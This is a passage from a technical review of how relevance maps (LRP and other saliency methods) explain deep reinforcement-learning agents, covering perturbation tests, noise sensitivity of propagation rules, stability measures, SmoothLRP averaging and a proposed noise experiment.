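Different methods scored highest for the action value and for the lead. In the game Frostbite, with black as the hiding colour, a method that covers small squares of the screen scored 5.65 for the action value and 0.59 for the lead. Puri and colleagues' method, designed to pick out what is specific to the chosen action, scored 1.53 and 1.22. Random maps scored only 0.51 and 0.16, so both methods had found parts of the screen that mattered to the agent. In Pacman, most of the methods frequently highlighted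 the score display, but Puri and colleagues' method did not in any map the researchers examined. The score is a good sign of how the game is going, but the agent doesn't need it to decide which way to turn.

The same applies to an LRP map of an action value. If the test measures only that value, a map could score well by highlighting whatever makes the situation promising. A map meant to explain why the agent chose "left" has to be tested on how much the value of "left" exceeds the values of the other actions. Helmboldt's test measures the game score rather than either quantity directly. The score depends on the agent's choices, but only through their accumulated effects over a whole game.

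The colour used to hide parts of the image also affected the results. In Pacman, maps made by covering squares with black scored 3.08 when the test also hid pixels with black, but 0.54 when it hid them with random values. Maps made with grey squares scored 0.32 and 2.98 in the same two tests. Random maps scored 0.53 and 0.85, so the black-square maps did worse than chance when the test used random values, and the grey-square maps did worse than chance when it used black. Huber and colleagues conclude that no method shows which region mattered most in general, and that each shows only what matters under one kind of change to the image.

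Huber and colleagues also ran the randomisation test on perturbation methods. Most passed, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed only slightly when the output layer was randomised. This method adds up the changes in all the outputs, so it measures how much a region affects the network overall, not how much it affects the chosen action. When Huber and colleagues changed it to measure only the chosen action's value, its maps depended much more on the output layer. Perturbation methods can therefore also fail to reflect the chosen action, but in this case the remedy was a change to one formula.

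### Changing the game itself

Blurring patches or removing pixels produces frames that could never occur in the game, so a network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it normally plays. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state and had the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can move objects and change the score.

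Atrey and colleagues tested the kind of claim that people make from saliency maps. All 46 claims in their survey relied on interpreting a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Some could not be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. They suggest stating claims in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what it does as a result.

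Besides the Breakout tunnel, they tested two claims about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pacman. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, changing it to random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Every change reduced the agent's reward, by differing amounts, so the agent did depend on the score. But the score's brightness on the maps followed almost the same course each time, so the maps didn't show which changes would reduce the reward most.

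The other claim, based on Atrey and colleagues' own impression of the maps, was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Across 1,000 frames, they found no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map. When they moved enemies closer or further away, the effect on brightness was close to zero.

None of these experiments used LRP. Huber and colleagues also point out that a false claim may come from a faulty map or from a person misreading an accurate one, and the experiments can't show which. The tunnel experiment has the same ambiguity. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel and expected the bright patch to follow, but a network can learn to treat the left and right sides of the screen differently. If it has, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves.

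The closest equivalent for LRP is the test in which Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks. They began with a prediction from the maps and included a control. Such checks are still uncommon. They observe that studies of agents typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and then interpret them by eye.

Their test showed that some agents depended on the bricks, but not that the bricks influenced any particular move. A test of a single decision could start from the map of Q_left − Q_right. If the ball has most of the relevance in that map, moving it slightly should change the agent's choice more often than moving the opponent's paddle by the same amount.

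## How noise in the observation changes a relevance map

Noise can change a relevance map in five ways:

- It changes the input values, which many propagation rules use to divide relevance.
- It can switch a hidden unit on or off.
- It can bring the denominator of a propagation rule close to zero.
- Under the argmax rule, it can change which contribution is the largest.
- It can change the agent's action, so that the map explains a different output.

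The first four can alter a map even if the agent's action stays the same.

### Input values in the shares

In a ReLU network, the basic rule makes an input's relevance equal to its value times its gradient. Noise in a pixel therefore changes that pixel's relevance even if every gradient stays the same. In the small network from earlier, the inputs are 1.0 for the ball, 0.5 for the paddle and 0.1 for the background (x₃), and the basic map for "left" is (−1.0, 2.5, 0.3). If noise lowers x₃ to 0.05, the background's relevance falls to 0.15 and the other two don't change. When the gradients stay the same, small noise has a small effect unless the pixel's gradient is very large.

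A map that depends on input values also depends on how those values are encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier on pixel values between 0 and 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which gave a second network with the same weights and outputs. The two networks had identical plain gradient maps but different basic-rule LRP maps. When they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the LRP map.

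The same thing happens in the small network if we add 0.5 to every input and set the biases of h₁ and h₂ to −0.5 and −1.0. Both hidden units and both action values stay the same, but the basic map changes to (−1.5, 5.0, 1.8), and the biases absorb the remaining −3.5. The background has six times as much relevance as before.

The example with compensating biases shows that some of the relevance in a map can come from the scale of the pixel values, although real noise doesn't come with such biases. The w-squared and flat rules avoid this problem in the lowest layer because they don't use pixel values to divide up relevance, so noise in a pixel can affect the map only by changing the neurons above it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used w-squared there for a different reason, to give black pixels some relevance.

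### A hidden unit switches off

Now suppose noise lowers x₃ from 0.10 to −0.05. The sum going into h₂ becomes −0.05, so the unit switches off. The value of "left" falls from 1.80 to 1.50 and the value of "right" from 1.75 to 0.75. The agent still chooses left, and by a wider margin.

The table shows the relevance map for "left" before and after the noise is added, with values in the order ball, paddle, background. The named rule again applies between the inputs and the hidden units, and the basic rule applies above the hidden units. The last column gives the sum of the absolute changes in the three values.

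| Rule | Map at x₃ = 0.10 | Map at x₃ = −0.05 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (−1.00, 2.50, 0.30) | (2.00, −0.50, 0) | 6.30 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.1 | (0.51, 1.13, 0.16) | (1.94, −0.44, 0) | 3.16 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | (0.38, 1.03, 0.15) | (1.88, −0.47, 0) | 3.15 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (2.70, −0.95, 0.05) | (3.00, −1.50, 0) | 0.90 |
| Z-plus | (1.50, 0.27, 0.03) | (1.50, 0, 0) | 0.30 |
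| W-squared | (1.25, 0.50, 0.05) | (1.20, 0.30, 0) | 0.30 |

The basic map reverses. The paddle was the main support for "left" and the ball counted against it, but after the noise the ball is the only support and the paddle counts against it. Under z-plus, the ball still has the most relevance, and the map changes by 0.30, the same amount the action value fell. Unit h₂ held 0.30 of the relevance, and z-plus can't split that into larger positive and negative amounts.

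The choice of software can affect how stable a relevance map is under noise. Many packages offer only the basic or epsilon rule, according to *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026), and both are among the three least stable rules in this example.

Much smaller noise can produce the same reversal. When x₃ falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the basic map changes from (−1.0, 2.5, 0.03) to (2.0, −0.5, 0), although the action value changes by only 0.03. Just before h₂ switches off, it passes relevance of −3 to the ball and +3 to the paddle. These cancel in the action value, so the value changes smoothly while the map jumps.

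*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proposes a measure of this kind of discontinuity, the largest value over all pairs of inputs of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the total change in the map, and the denominator is the distance between the inputs. For the two observations above, the ratio is about 300 under the basic rule and 1.5 under z-plus. If we halve the distance by using 0.005 and −0.005, the ratio doubles to about 600 under the basic rule and stays at 1.5 under z-plus.

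The paper illustrates the problem with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two positive inputs. For inputs of 1.01 and 1.00, the basic rule gives relevances of 1.01 and 0, and swapping the inputs also swaps the relevances. The z-plus rule gives 0.51 and 0.50, so swapping the inputs makes almost no difference. The paper also tests a digit classifier on a handwritten 2 that moves gradually across the image. The network's output varied little, but the gradient-based maps varied strongly. Only LRP with rules from deep Taylor decomposition gave reasonably continuous maps.

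*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) explains the cause geometrically. A ReLU network's output forms a surface with ridges, and two nearby inputs can have very different gradients if they lie on opposite sides of a ridge. The paper covers gradient methods but not LRP. Its argument still applies to LRP's basic rule, because that rule is equivalent to gradient times input. An Atari network has more than 20,000 hidden units, so noise across a whole frame will probably switch some of them on or off, though most will matter far less than h₂ does here.

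The jump in the basic map reflects a real change in the network. At x₃ = 0.10, a slight increase in the ball's input lowers the value of "left", while at x₃ = −0.05 it raises it. The z-plus map doesn't register this change. Someone who wants to know how the agent would respond to a slightly different ball position needs that information. But the jump is misleading for someone asking what supports the value of "left", because that value fell by only a sixth.

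One way to soften the jump is to replace ReLU, only while making the map, with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(kz)) / k

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports that replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that gets closer to ReLU as its parameter k increases, makes both gradient and LRP maps of classifiers more robust to deliberate manipulation, a harsher test than random noise. In the small network with ReLU, gradient times input gives the ball a relevance of −1.0 at x₃ = 0.01 and 2.0 at x₃ = −0.01. With softplus and k = 10, these values become 0.43 and 0.57.

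For an agent, though, the smoothed network may choose a different action. At the original x₃ of 0.10, softplus raises h₂ from 0.10 to 0.13. The value of "left" becomes 1.89 and the value of "right" becomes 2.06, so the smoothed network chooses "right". Anyone using this method should check that the original and smoothed networks choose the same action.

### Denominators close to zero

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) blame the basic rule's poor maps on small denominators, which make the relevance shares very large. They trained a small network to classify digits on an uneven grey background. The network reached 91% validation accuracy, but its basic-rule maps were not a useful guide to the digits.

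Large shares don't always produce large messages. If x₃ is 0.001, the shares of h₂ are −1,000 for the ball, 1,000 for the paddle and 1 for the background. But h₂ has a relevance of only 0.003, so the messages are −3, 3 and 0.003. The ball and paddle messages stay near −3 and 3 as h₂ approaches zero, so the map jumps when the unit switches off.

Messages can grow without limit if the denominator leaves out the bias, as it does in Nyiri and Gibaru's version of the basic rule. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 1.00 and −0.98 and has a bias of 0.50, so its activation is 0.52. Let its relevance also be 0.52. With the bias in the denominator, the messages are 1.00 and −0.98. Without it, the denominator is 0.02 and the messages are 26.0 and −25.5.

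If noise then lowers the first contribution to 0.97, the neuron's activation falls only to 0.49. But the denominator without the bias becomes −0.01, so both messages change sign, to −47.5 and 48.0. With the bias included, they would be 0.97 and −0.98.

The epsilon rule of Bach and colleagues limits the size of these messages, but they can still change sign because ε takes the sign of the sum it is added to. With ε = 0.1 and the bias left out, the first message goes from 4.3 to −4.3. The z-plus rule avoids the sign change because its denominator contains only positive contributions. It can still be unstable if those contributions are tiny and a large bias keeps the neuron active, since slight noise can then change how a lot of relevance is split.

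Nyiri and Gibaru's rule multiplies each contribution by the neuron's relevance and divides by the neuron's number of inputs, so it has no small denominators in ordinary layers and no parameter to tune. In the small network, the map for "left" changes only from (0.81, −0.14, 0.01) to (0.75, −0.19, 0) when h₂ switches off. However, the first map adds up to 0.68 rather than the action value of 1.8. The rule also favours strongly active neurons, because the relevance a neuron passes on grows with the sum of its inputs. Nyiri and Gibaru tested it on image classifiers, not agents.

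### A new winner under the argmax rule

Under the argmax rule of Huber, Schiller and André, noise doesn't change where a neuron sends its relevance until a different input becomes the largest contributor. In h₂, the paddle contributes 1.0 and the background 0.1, so the background's contribution would have to rise by more than 0.9 to exceed the paddle's.

A neuron in an Atari network has hundreds of inputs, and its two largest contributions may be much closer in size. Noise can then change which one is largest, even if no unit has switched off and the action value has barely moved. The total relevance stays the same, so checking conservation would not reveal the change.

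Huber, Schiller and André apply the rule twice, from the third convolutional layer to the second and then from the second to the first. If a different neuron in the second layer receives the relevance, the relevance therefore also follows a new path to the first layer. A user could check this risk by recording how much relevance passes through neurons whose two largest contributions differ by less than the expected noise.

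### A different action

If noise raises x₃ from 0.10 to 0.15, the value of "left" rises to 1.95 and the value of "right" to 2.25, so the agent now goes right. These are the z-plus maps:

| Action explained | x₃ | Ball | Paddle | Background | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Left | 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 1.95 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.75 |
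| Right | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 2.25 |

If a user always explains the chosen action, the map changes from (1.50, 0.27, 0.03) to (0.75, 1.30, 0.20), and the paddle replaces the ball as the most important input. Most of this change comes from explaining a different output, because the noise switched the chosen action from "left" to "right". The paddle was already the most important input for "right" before the noise, and the ball is still the most important for "left" after it. Mapping the original action on the noisy observation separates the effect of switching outputs from the effect of noise on the map for a single output.

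The map of the difference between the action values, Q_left − Q_right, explains the switch better. Under the basic rule, it goes from (8.00, −7.25, −0.70) to (8.00, −7.25, −1.05). Only the background's relevance changes, which lowers the total from 0.05 to −0.30, so the map correctly shows that the background caused the agent to change its action.

The two action values were so close that an increase of less than 0.01 in x₃ would have changed the action. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in Breakout. Noise is therefore most likely to change the action, and with it the relevance map, when the choice between actions matters least.

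Something similar can happen when a robot outputs torques instead of choosing from a list of actions, and a torque crosses zero. With Kim and Choi's sign corrections, the map shows what pushed the motor forwards when the torque is slightly positive and what pushed it backwards when the torque is slightly negative. Both maps contain very little relevance, but both appear at full strength if the user divides each by its own largest value for display. Bach and colleagues warn that scaling each image separately can make input noise look important, and suggest using the largest value across a set of images instead.

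### LRP as a product of matrices

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan give a mathematical account of how far relevance values can vary. They write each layer's propagation rule as a matrix M, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. For a network with n layers, the map is

R = M₁M₂ ⋯ Mₙq

where q says which output to explain, with a 1 for that output and 0 for the rest. Relevance therefore starts at 1 instead of at the action value. In the small network, the top layer divides the relevance of "left" into 0.833 for h₁ and 0.167 for h₂. Under z-plus, the bottom layer is

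M₁ = [1 0; 0 0.909; 0 0.091]

where semicolons separate the rows for the ball, paddle and background. The product is (0.833, 0.152, 0.015), and multiplying it by the action value of 1.8 gives the usual z-plus map. In these terms, noise can change the entries of the matrices, and a change of action replaces q.

A gradient is also a product of one matrix per layer, by the chain rule. But those matrices contain the weights, so doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the gradient. The beta rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 + β, uses only ratios of contributions, and doubling the weights leaves these ratios unchanged. Binder and colleagues can therefore bound the range of its relevance values without knowing the size of the weights, whereas their bound for gradients depends on the size of the weights in every layer.

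For β = 0, which is z-plus, every share lies between 0 and 1, and so does every relevance value. The range is 1 however many layers the network has. For β above zero, the range is at most

2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With β = 1 and five layers, as in the standard Atari network, this comes to 16 × 3 × 16 = 768.

The limit grows with depth because a neuron with a relevance of 1 can send out +2 and −1 when β = 1. The total size of the relevance, ignoring signs, can therefore triple at each layer. Tripling five times gives 243, so the steps of the proof would support a tighter limit than 768.

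The gamma rule also has a limit, but only if γ is above 1 and large enough to keep negative contributions from dominating, which rules out the γ of 0.1 in the table above. For five layers, the limit is about 329 at γ = 4 and 30 at γ = 100. As γ grows, the limit approaches 16, but the rule itself approaches z-plus, whose range is 1, so this limit is also loose.

### How many noisy samples an average needs

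One response to noise is to make maps of many noisy copies of an observation and average them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number of copies that is sure to be enough. If each relevance value lies within a range r, the average will be within t of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of copies is

m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, t and δ are both 0.05. With β = 0 the range is 1, and the formula gives 3.69 / 0.005, or 738 copies. With β = 1 the range is 768, which multiplies the number of copies by 768² (589,824), giving about 435 million. The tighter range of 243 would reduce this to about 44 million, which is still impractical.

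These worst-case figures allow for relevance values that jump between the two ends of the range. Real maps may vary far less and need far fewer copies. The comparison shows how much weaker the guarantee is for β = 1, but not how much less stable its maps are in practice.

The error of 0.05 is also a share of the total relevance. An Atari observation has 28,224 input numbers, so the average share under z-plus is about 0.000035, less than a thousandth of that error. The guarantee is more useful for a whole object such as the ball. The ball's combined share under z-plus also lies between 0 and 1, so 738 copies are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

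Even then, the guarantee covers only the average and doesn't limit how far one disturbance can shift a map. With the argmax rule, for example, shares are always 0 or 1, so relevance values have the same range of 1 as with z-plus, and 738 copies are again enough. But a single change of winner can still move all of a neuron's relevance from one input to another.

Averaging also doesn't remove a method's dependence on how the pixels are encoded. Kindermans and colleagues found that LRP maps averaged over noisy copies still changed when they shifted the pixel values, even though the network's output stayed the same.

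If the action changes between copies, the average may not explain either action. Suppose x₃ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The agent goes left in the first case, with a z-plus map of (1.50, 0.14, 0.01), and right in the second, with a map of (0.75, 1.30, 0.20). The average approaches (1.13, 0.72, 0.10), which ranks the ball first even though the paddle ranks first whenever the agent goes right. Explaining the same action in every copy avoids this mixture, but the average then doesn't show why noise changes the agent's action.

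## Measured stability under noise and the effect of averaging

The small network shows which propagation rules ought to be stable, but nobody appears to have published a test that adds increasing noise to a real agent's observations and measures how much its LRP maps change. Quantitative work on agents' saliency maps is rare. Beylier and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had analysed such maps systematically, including Lapuschkin and colleagues' work on Breakout. The closest evidence comes from noise tests on agents, using other saliency methods or none, and from tests of LRP on image classifiers.

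### Measures of stability

Let R(x) be the map for an observation x, and let x′ be a slightly disturbed copy of x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a small distance r of the observation:

max ‖R(x′) − R(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change by the size of the disturbance, which gives the local Lipschitz ratio:

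max ‖R(x′) − R(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over the same neighbourhood

Under the basic rule, this ratio has no upper limit where a hidden unit switches off, as in the earlier example. But max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the map's values do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that limiting the ratio is a stricter requirement than continuity, since a map can change very steeply without jumping.

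Both measures penalise a map for changing even when the network itself has started to behave differently. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore compare the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs, f:

max ‖(R(x′) − R(x)) / R(x)‖ / ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

The numerator divides the change in each input's relevance by its original relevance, so it measures proportional change. Another version replaces the outputs with a hidden layer's activations, to detect cases where the network produces the same output through different internal computations.

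The table applies these measures to the earlier example in which noise lowers the background input from 0.10 to −0.05 and switches off a hidden unit. Its values are for that one disturbance, not the maximum over a neighbourhood.

| Measure | Basic rule | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the map | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| Change in the map / change in the input | 28.4 | 1.8 |
| Proportional change in the map / change in the outputs | 3.2 | 1.4 |

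The basic rule is about 15 times less stable than z-plus on the first two measures, but only 2.4 times less stable on the third. Under z-plus, the background loses all of its 0.03 relevance, and the third measure gives this the same weight as the paddle losing all of its 0.27. On an Atari frame, thousands of pixels with almost no relevance could dominate the result, and a pixel with exactly zero relevance would make it undefined. Dividing the ordinary change in the map by the change in the outputs is safer for LRP maps.

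Researchers usually estimate the maximum from random samples. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a gradient-based method for classifiers, divides each map by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) so that an overall increase in brightness doesn't count as a change. It then takes the largest ratio over ten random disturbances of up to 0.02 per input, though ten samples can easily miss the worst case.

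A map that never changes gets a perfect score on all these measures, as Yeh and colleagues point out.

### Fixed and free actions

Agarwal and colleagues count only disturbances that leave the predicted class unchanged. For an agent, this would exclude near-ties between actions where noise changes the choice, which are common in Breakout. It is better to keep every disturbance and take two readings. The fixed-action reading is the explanation of the original action on the noisy observation, and the free-action reading is the explanation of whichever action the agent now prefers.

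In the earlier example where noise makes the agent switch from "left" to "right", the z-plus map for "left" changes by 0.12. If the explanation also switches to "right", the map changes by 1.29, more than ten times as much.

A robot's torques are continuous, so noise nearly always changes them a little, and there is no switch between discrete actions. The fixed reading then means explaining the same motor with the same sign convention, even if its torque crosses zero.

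### Noise tests on agents, without LRP

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test that added increasingly severe noise to Atari agents' observations and recorded how their scores fell. With some caveats, agents that represent their policy directly appeared more robust than the others. The test measured the stability of the agents' play and did not compare saliency maps.

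Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of agents' saliency maps in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, but they did not test LRP. They introduced VisionMask, a second network that takes the agent's observation and produces a mask for each action. They trained it so that the agent still chooses that action when it receives only the region the mask selects, and has no clear preference when it receives only the rest.

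The table gives local Lipschitz estimates, as percentages, for VisionMask and five baselines: LIME, RISE, the perturbation methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Puri and colleagues, and Explainer, which also trains a network to produce masks. Lower values mean more stable maps.

| Environment | LIME | RISE | Greydanus | Puri | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 69.4 | 1.9 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
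| Enduro | 47.9 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Seaquest | 17.3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 9.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| VizDoom | 22.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 3.89 |
| Highway driving | 52.7 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.14 |

RISE was the most stable method in every environment and LIME the least. VisionMask was never among the two most stable methods, although it did best on most of the faithfulness tests. Zuo and colleagues attribute RISE's stability to its using the same kind of perturbation as the stability test. RISE's maps were also almost uniform, and a completely uniform map would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Their sparseness scores were 2% or less, compared with 48% to 98% for VisionMask.

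Scores also depended heavily on the environment. The method of Greydanus and colleagues scored 0.12 in Seaquest and 20.8 in Super Mario Bros, so a result from one game may not hold in another. The Super Mario figures are uncertain, because VisionMask's default version scored 38.0 in the main comparison and 62.6 in a later test of its components. The formula doesn't require the action to stay the same, so some of the instability may come from changes of action.

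### Tests of LRP on classifiers

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LRP's epsilon rule and six other methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Ordinary Gaussian noise barely changed the predicted probability but considerably changed the maps the methods produced. They also searched near each of 100 digits for the disturbance with the highest Lipschitz ratio. These disturbances significantly affected every method, LIME most of all.

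Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, compared several LRP rules on VGG16, a standard image classifier. They measured the average change in the map under small Gaussian noise:

| Method | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 1.16 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, tuned | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule, tuned | 0.27 |

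(Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one.)

The three LRP rules rank in the same order as in the small network, and changing the rule moved LRP from last place to first. But the comparison favours the tuned rules. Zhang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to choose a separate parameter for every layer to optimise measures such as sensitivity, while the basic rule has nothing to tune. Some scores also don't fit their definitions. The paper gives average sensitivity a range of 0 to 1, which the basic rule exceeds, and it defines faithfulness as a correlation but reports values as high as 2.24. The order of the rules is more believable than the exact figures. The comparison did not include z-plus.

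Results from other benchmarks are less clear. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019), guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and the related method CAM were more robust than LRP and five other methods when part of the image was masked. However, guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test on classifiers, so its robustness is little reason to prefer it.

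*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) evaluated LRP and 16 other methods with 20 measures, six of them for robustness. Measures meant to assess the same quality often ranked a method very differently. For gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. A claim that one LRP rule is more stable than another should therefore rest on more than one measure.

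### Deliberate manipulation

A deliberate attack tests the worst-case change in a map rather than the typical change under random noise. In their work on smoothed geometry, Wang and colleagues define an attack as a search for a small disturbance that changes the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They compare the maps before and after the attack using the overlap between the highest-scoring inputs, the correlation between rankings, the angle between the maps and the distance that the map's centre of mass moves. The last measure would suit a game-playing agent because it shows how far the highlighted region has moved across the screen.

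Their experiments covered gradient methods on image classifiers and left out LRP. Gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the input withstood the attacks better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They also proved that the Lipschitz ratio of an averaged gradient map is at most 2F/σ², where F is the largest absolute output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With F = 2 and σ = 0.05, this bound is 1,600, so it guarantees very little at low noise levels.

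Training can also make maps harder to manipulate. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes penalising large weights, using smoother activation functions and reducing the curvature of the network's output. But retraining an agent this way would produce a different policy, so the more stable map would no longer explain the original agent.

### SmoothLRP

Averaging over noisy copies leaves the agent as it is. Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, apply it to LRP as follows:

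1. Copy the observation and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input.
2. Run the network on the noisy copy and propagate relevance back from the output of interest, using any LRP rule.
3. Repeat with new noise until there are m maps.
4. Average the maps input by input.

In symbols, the result is

R_smooth(x) = (1/m) Σₖ R(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Raulf and colleagues tested averaging on VGG16 with 50 noisy copies per image and a σ of 0.05. On a picture of a castle, they saw "minor improvements" for every rule they tried. For each of 300 other images, they averaged maps made with a mixture of rules, and the background became less noisy in almost every case. Six people compared plain and averaged maps and tended to prefer the plain ones when these showed more edges and detail, which averaging often removes.

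These judgements were all made by eye, and the paper gives no measure of how much more stable the maps became. The closest figures come from Yeh and colleagues, who in one experiment multiplied gradients by the image minus a baseline. With a black baseline and a ReLU network, this produces the same map as the basic rule. Averaging roughly halved max-sensitivity on handwritten digits (0.56 to 0.28) and on ImageNet photographs (1.16 to 0.59), but made no difference on CIFAR-10's small colour images (1.15 both times).

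The small network shows why averaging helps. When the background input falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the ball's relevance under the basic rule jumps from −1.0 to 2.0. If we add noise with a σ of 0.05 to all three inputs and average over an unlimited number of copies, the ball's relevance changes only from 0.43 to 0.62. But with 50 copies, each average has a typical sampling error of about 0.2, as large as the change, so two runs on the same observation could differ as much as the maps of the two observations. Using the same 50 noise patterns for both observations would remove most of this error.

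Fifty copies require 50 forward and 50 backward passes per time step, compared with one of each for plain LRP. At 15 decisions per second, that is 750 of each per second of play, although a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. A robot arm with separate maps for seven motors needs 350 backward passes per time step. Binder and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

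The 50 maps also show how much each pixel's relevance varies, so measuring this requires no extra maps. Raulf and colleagues found that the variation was higher for images that someone had altered to fool the classifier. A simple threshold on this variation detected 138 of 253 such images. For an agent, the variation could show a viewer which parts of a relevance map to distrust.

### Stability against fidelity

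Averaging makes a map more stable by moving it away from the map of the actual observation. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, call the distance between the two maps the fidelity error. For gradient maps, they prove an upper limit on this error that grows in proportion to the noise level σ. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured error also rose steadily as they added noise.

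The study tested whether two networks trained on different data give similar maps of the same image, which is different from stability under input noise. For two classifiers that each learned from half a million ImageNet pictures, averaging the gradient maps over 100 noisy copies raised the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels from 0.06 to 0.12. This doesn't show that LRP maps become more stable under sensor noise. Anyone can calculate the fidelity error for SmoothLRP too.

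In the small network with a background input of 0.01, the basic map is (−1.000, 2.500, 0.030) without averaging and (0.427, 1.195, 0.040) with it. The two maps are 1.93 apart, and averaging changes the ball's relevance for "left" from negative to positive. The averaged map sums to 1.662, the average action value over the noisy copies, rather than the actual value of 1.530.

An averaged map can explain the network's output better than the original map. Yeh and colleagues tested how well a map predicts the change in the output when part of the image changes substantially. On handwritten digits, averaging reduced the prediction error of gradient maps from 4.12 to 1.84 and their max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. The plain gradient is exact only very close to the image, so an average over a neighbourhood can better predict the effect of larger changes.

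Investigating a single strange move by an agent requires the plain relevance map, because the move may depend on a hidden unit that averaging smooths over. The averaged map is more useful for finding out what the agent relies on when its camera is slightly noisy.

Averaging may not make maps more stable. Agarwal and colleagues found that averaged gradients were the most stable of seven methods on three tabular datasets, by an average of 12.7% when they measured stability relative to the network's behaviour. Klein and colleagues found that averaging did not substantially improve robustness on their benchmark.

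### A noise test for an agent

Anyone with a trained Atari agent and LRP software could run the missing experiment:

1. Record 1,000 observations from normal play, spread over several games, and note how far the best action's value is ahead of the second best.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixel range, making ten noisy copies of each observation at each level. For a robot, scale the noise to the normal variation of each sensor.
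3. Make maps of the clean and noisy observations with the basic, epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, z-plus and argmax rules. Keep the rule for the lowest layer the same at first, then vary it separately.
4. For each noisy copy, explain both the original action and the action the agent now prefers.
5. Divide each map by its length and measure its distance from the clean map. Report the average and the largest distance, along with the change in each object's share of relevance.
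6. Repeat the measurement with random maps.
7. Let the agent play 30 full games at each noise level, and record how much reward it loses and how often noise changes its action.

Applying six rules with two readings each to the 50,000 noisy copies takes up to 600,000 backward passes. SmoothLRP with 50 copies would raise this to 30 million, so it makes sense to test averaging on only 100 of the observations.

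After step 5, two unrelated maps with equally many positive and negative values are typically about 1.41 apart, but two unrelated maps of uniformly distributed positive values are only about 0.71 apart. Z-plus would therefore seem more stable than the basic rule even if both produced pure noise. Shuffling the pixels of each rule's own maps produces random maps that are a fair baseline, because it changes only the arrangement of the values. Each map needs a new shuffle, since using the same one for every map would preserve the distances between them.

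The loss of reward helps interpret the distances. If the agent plays as well as before and rarely changes its action, but the fixed-action maps change almost as much as the shuffled ones, the rule is too unstable to use at that noise level. If only the free-action maps change, the agent is probably switching between nearly equal actions. Once the noise ruins the agent's play, its maps should change, so a rule whose maps stay the same is suspect.

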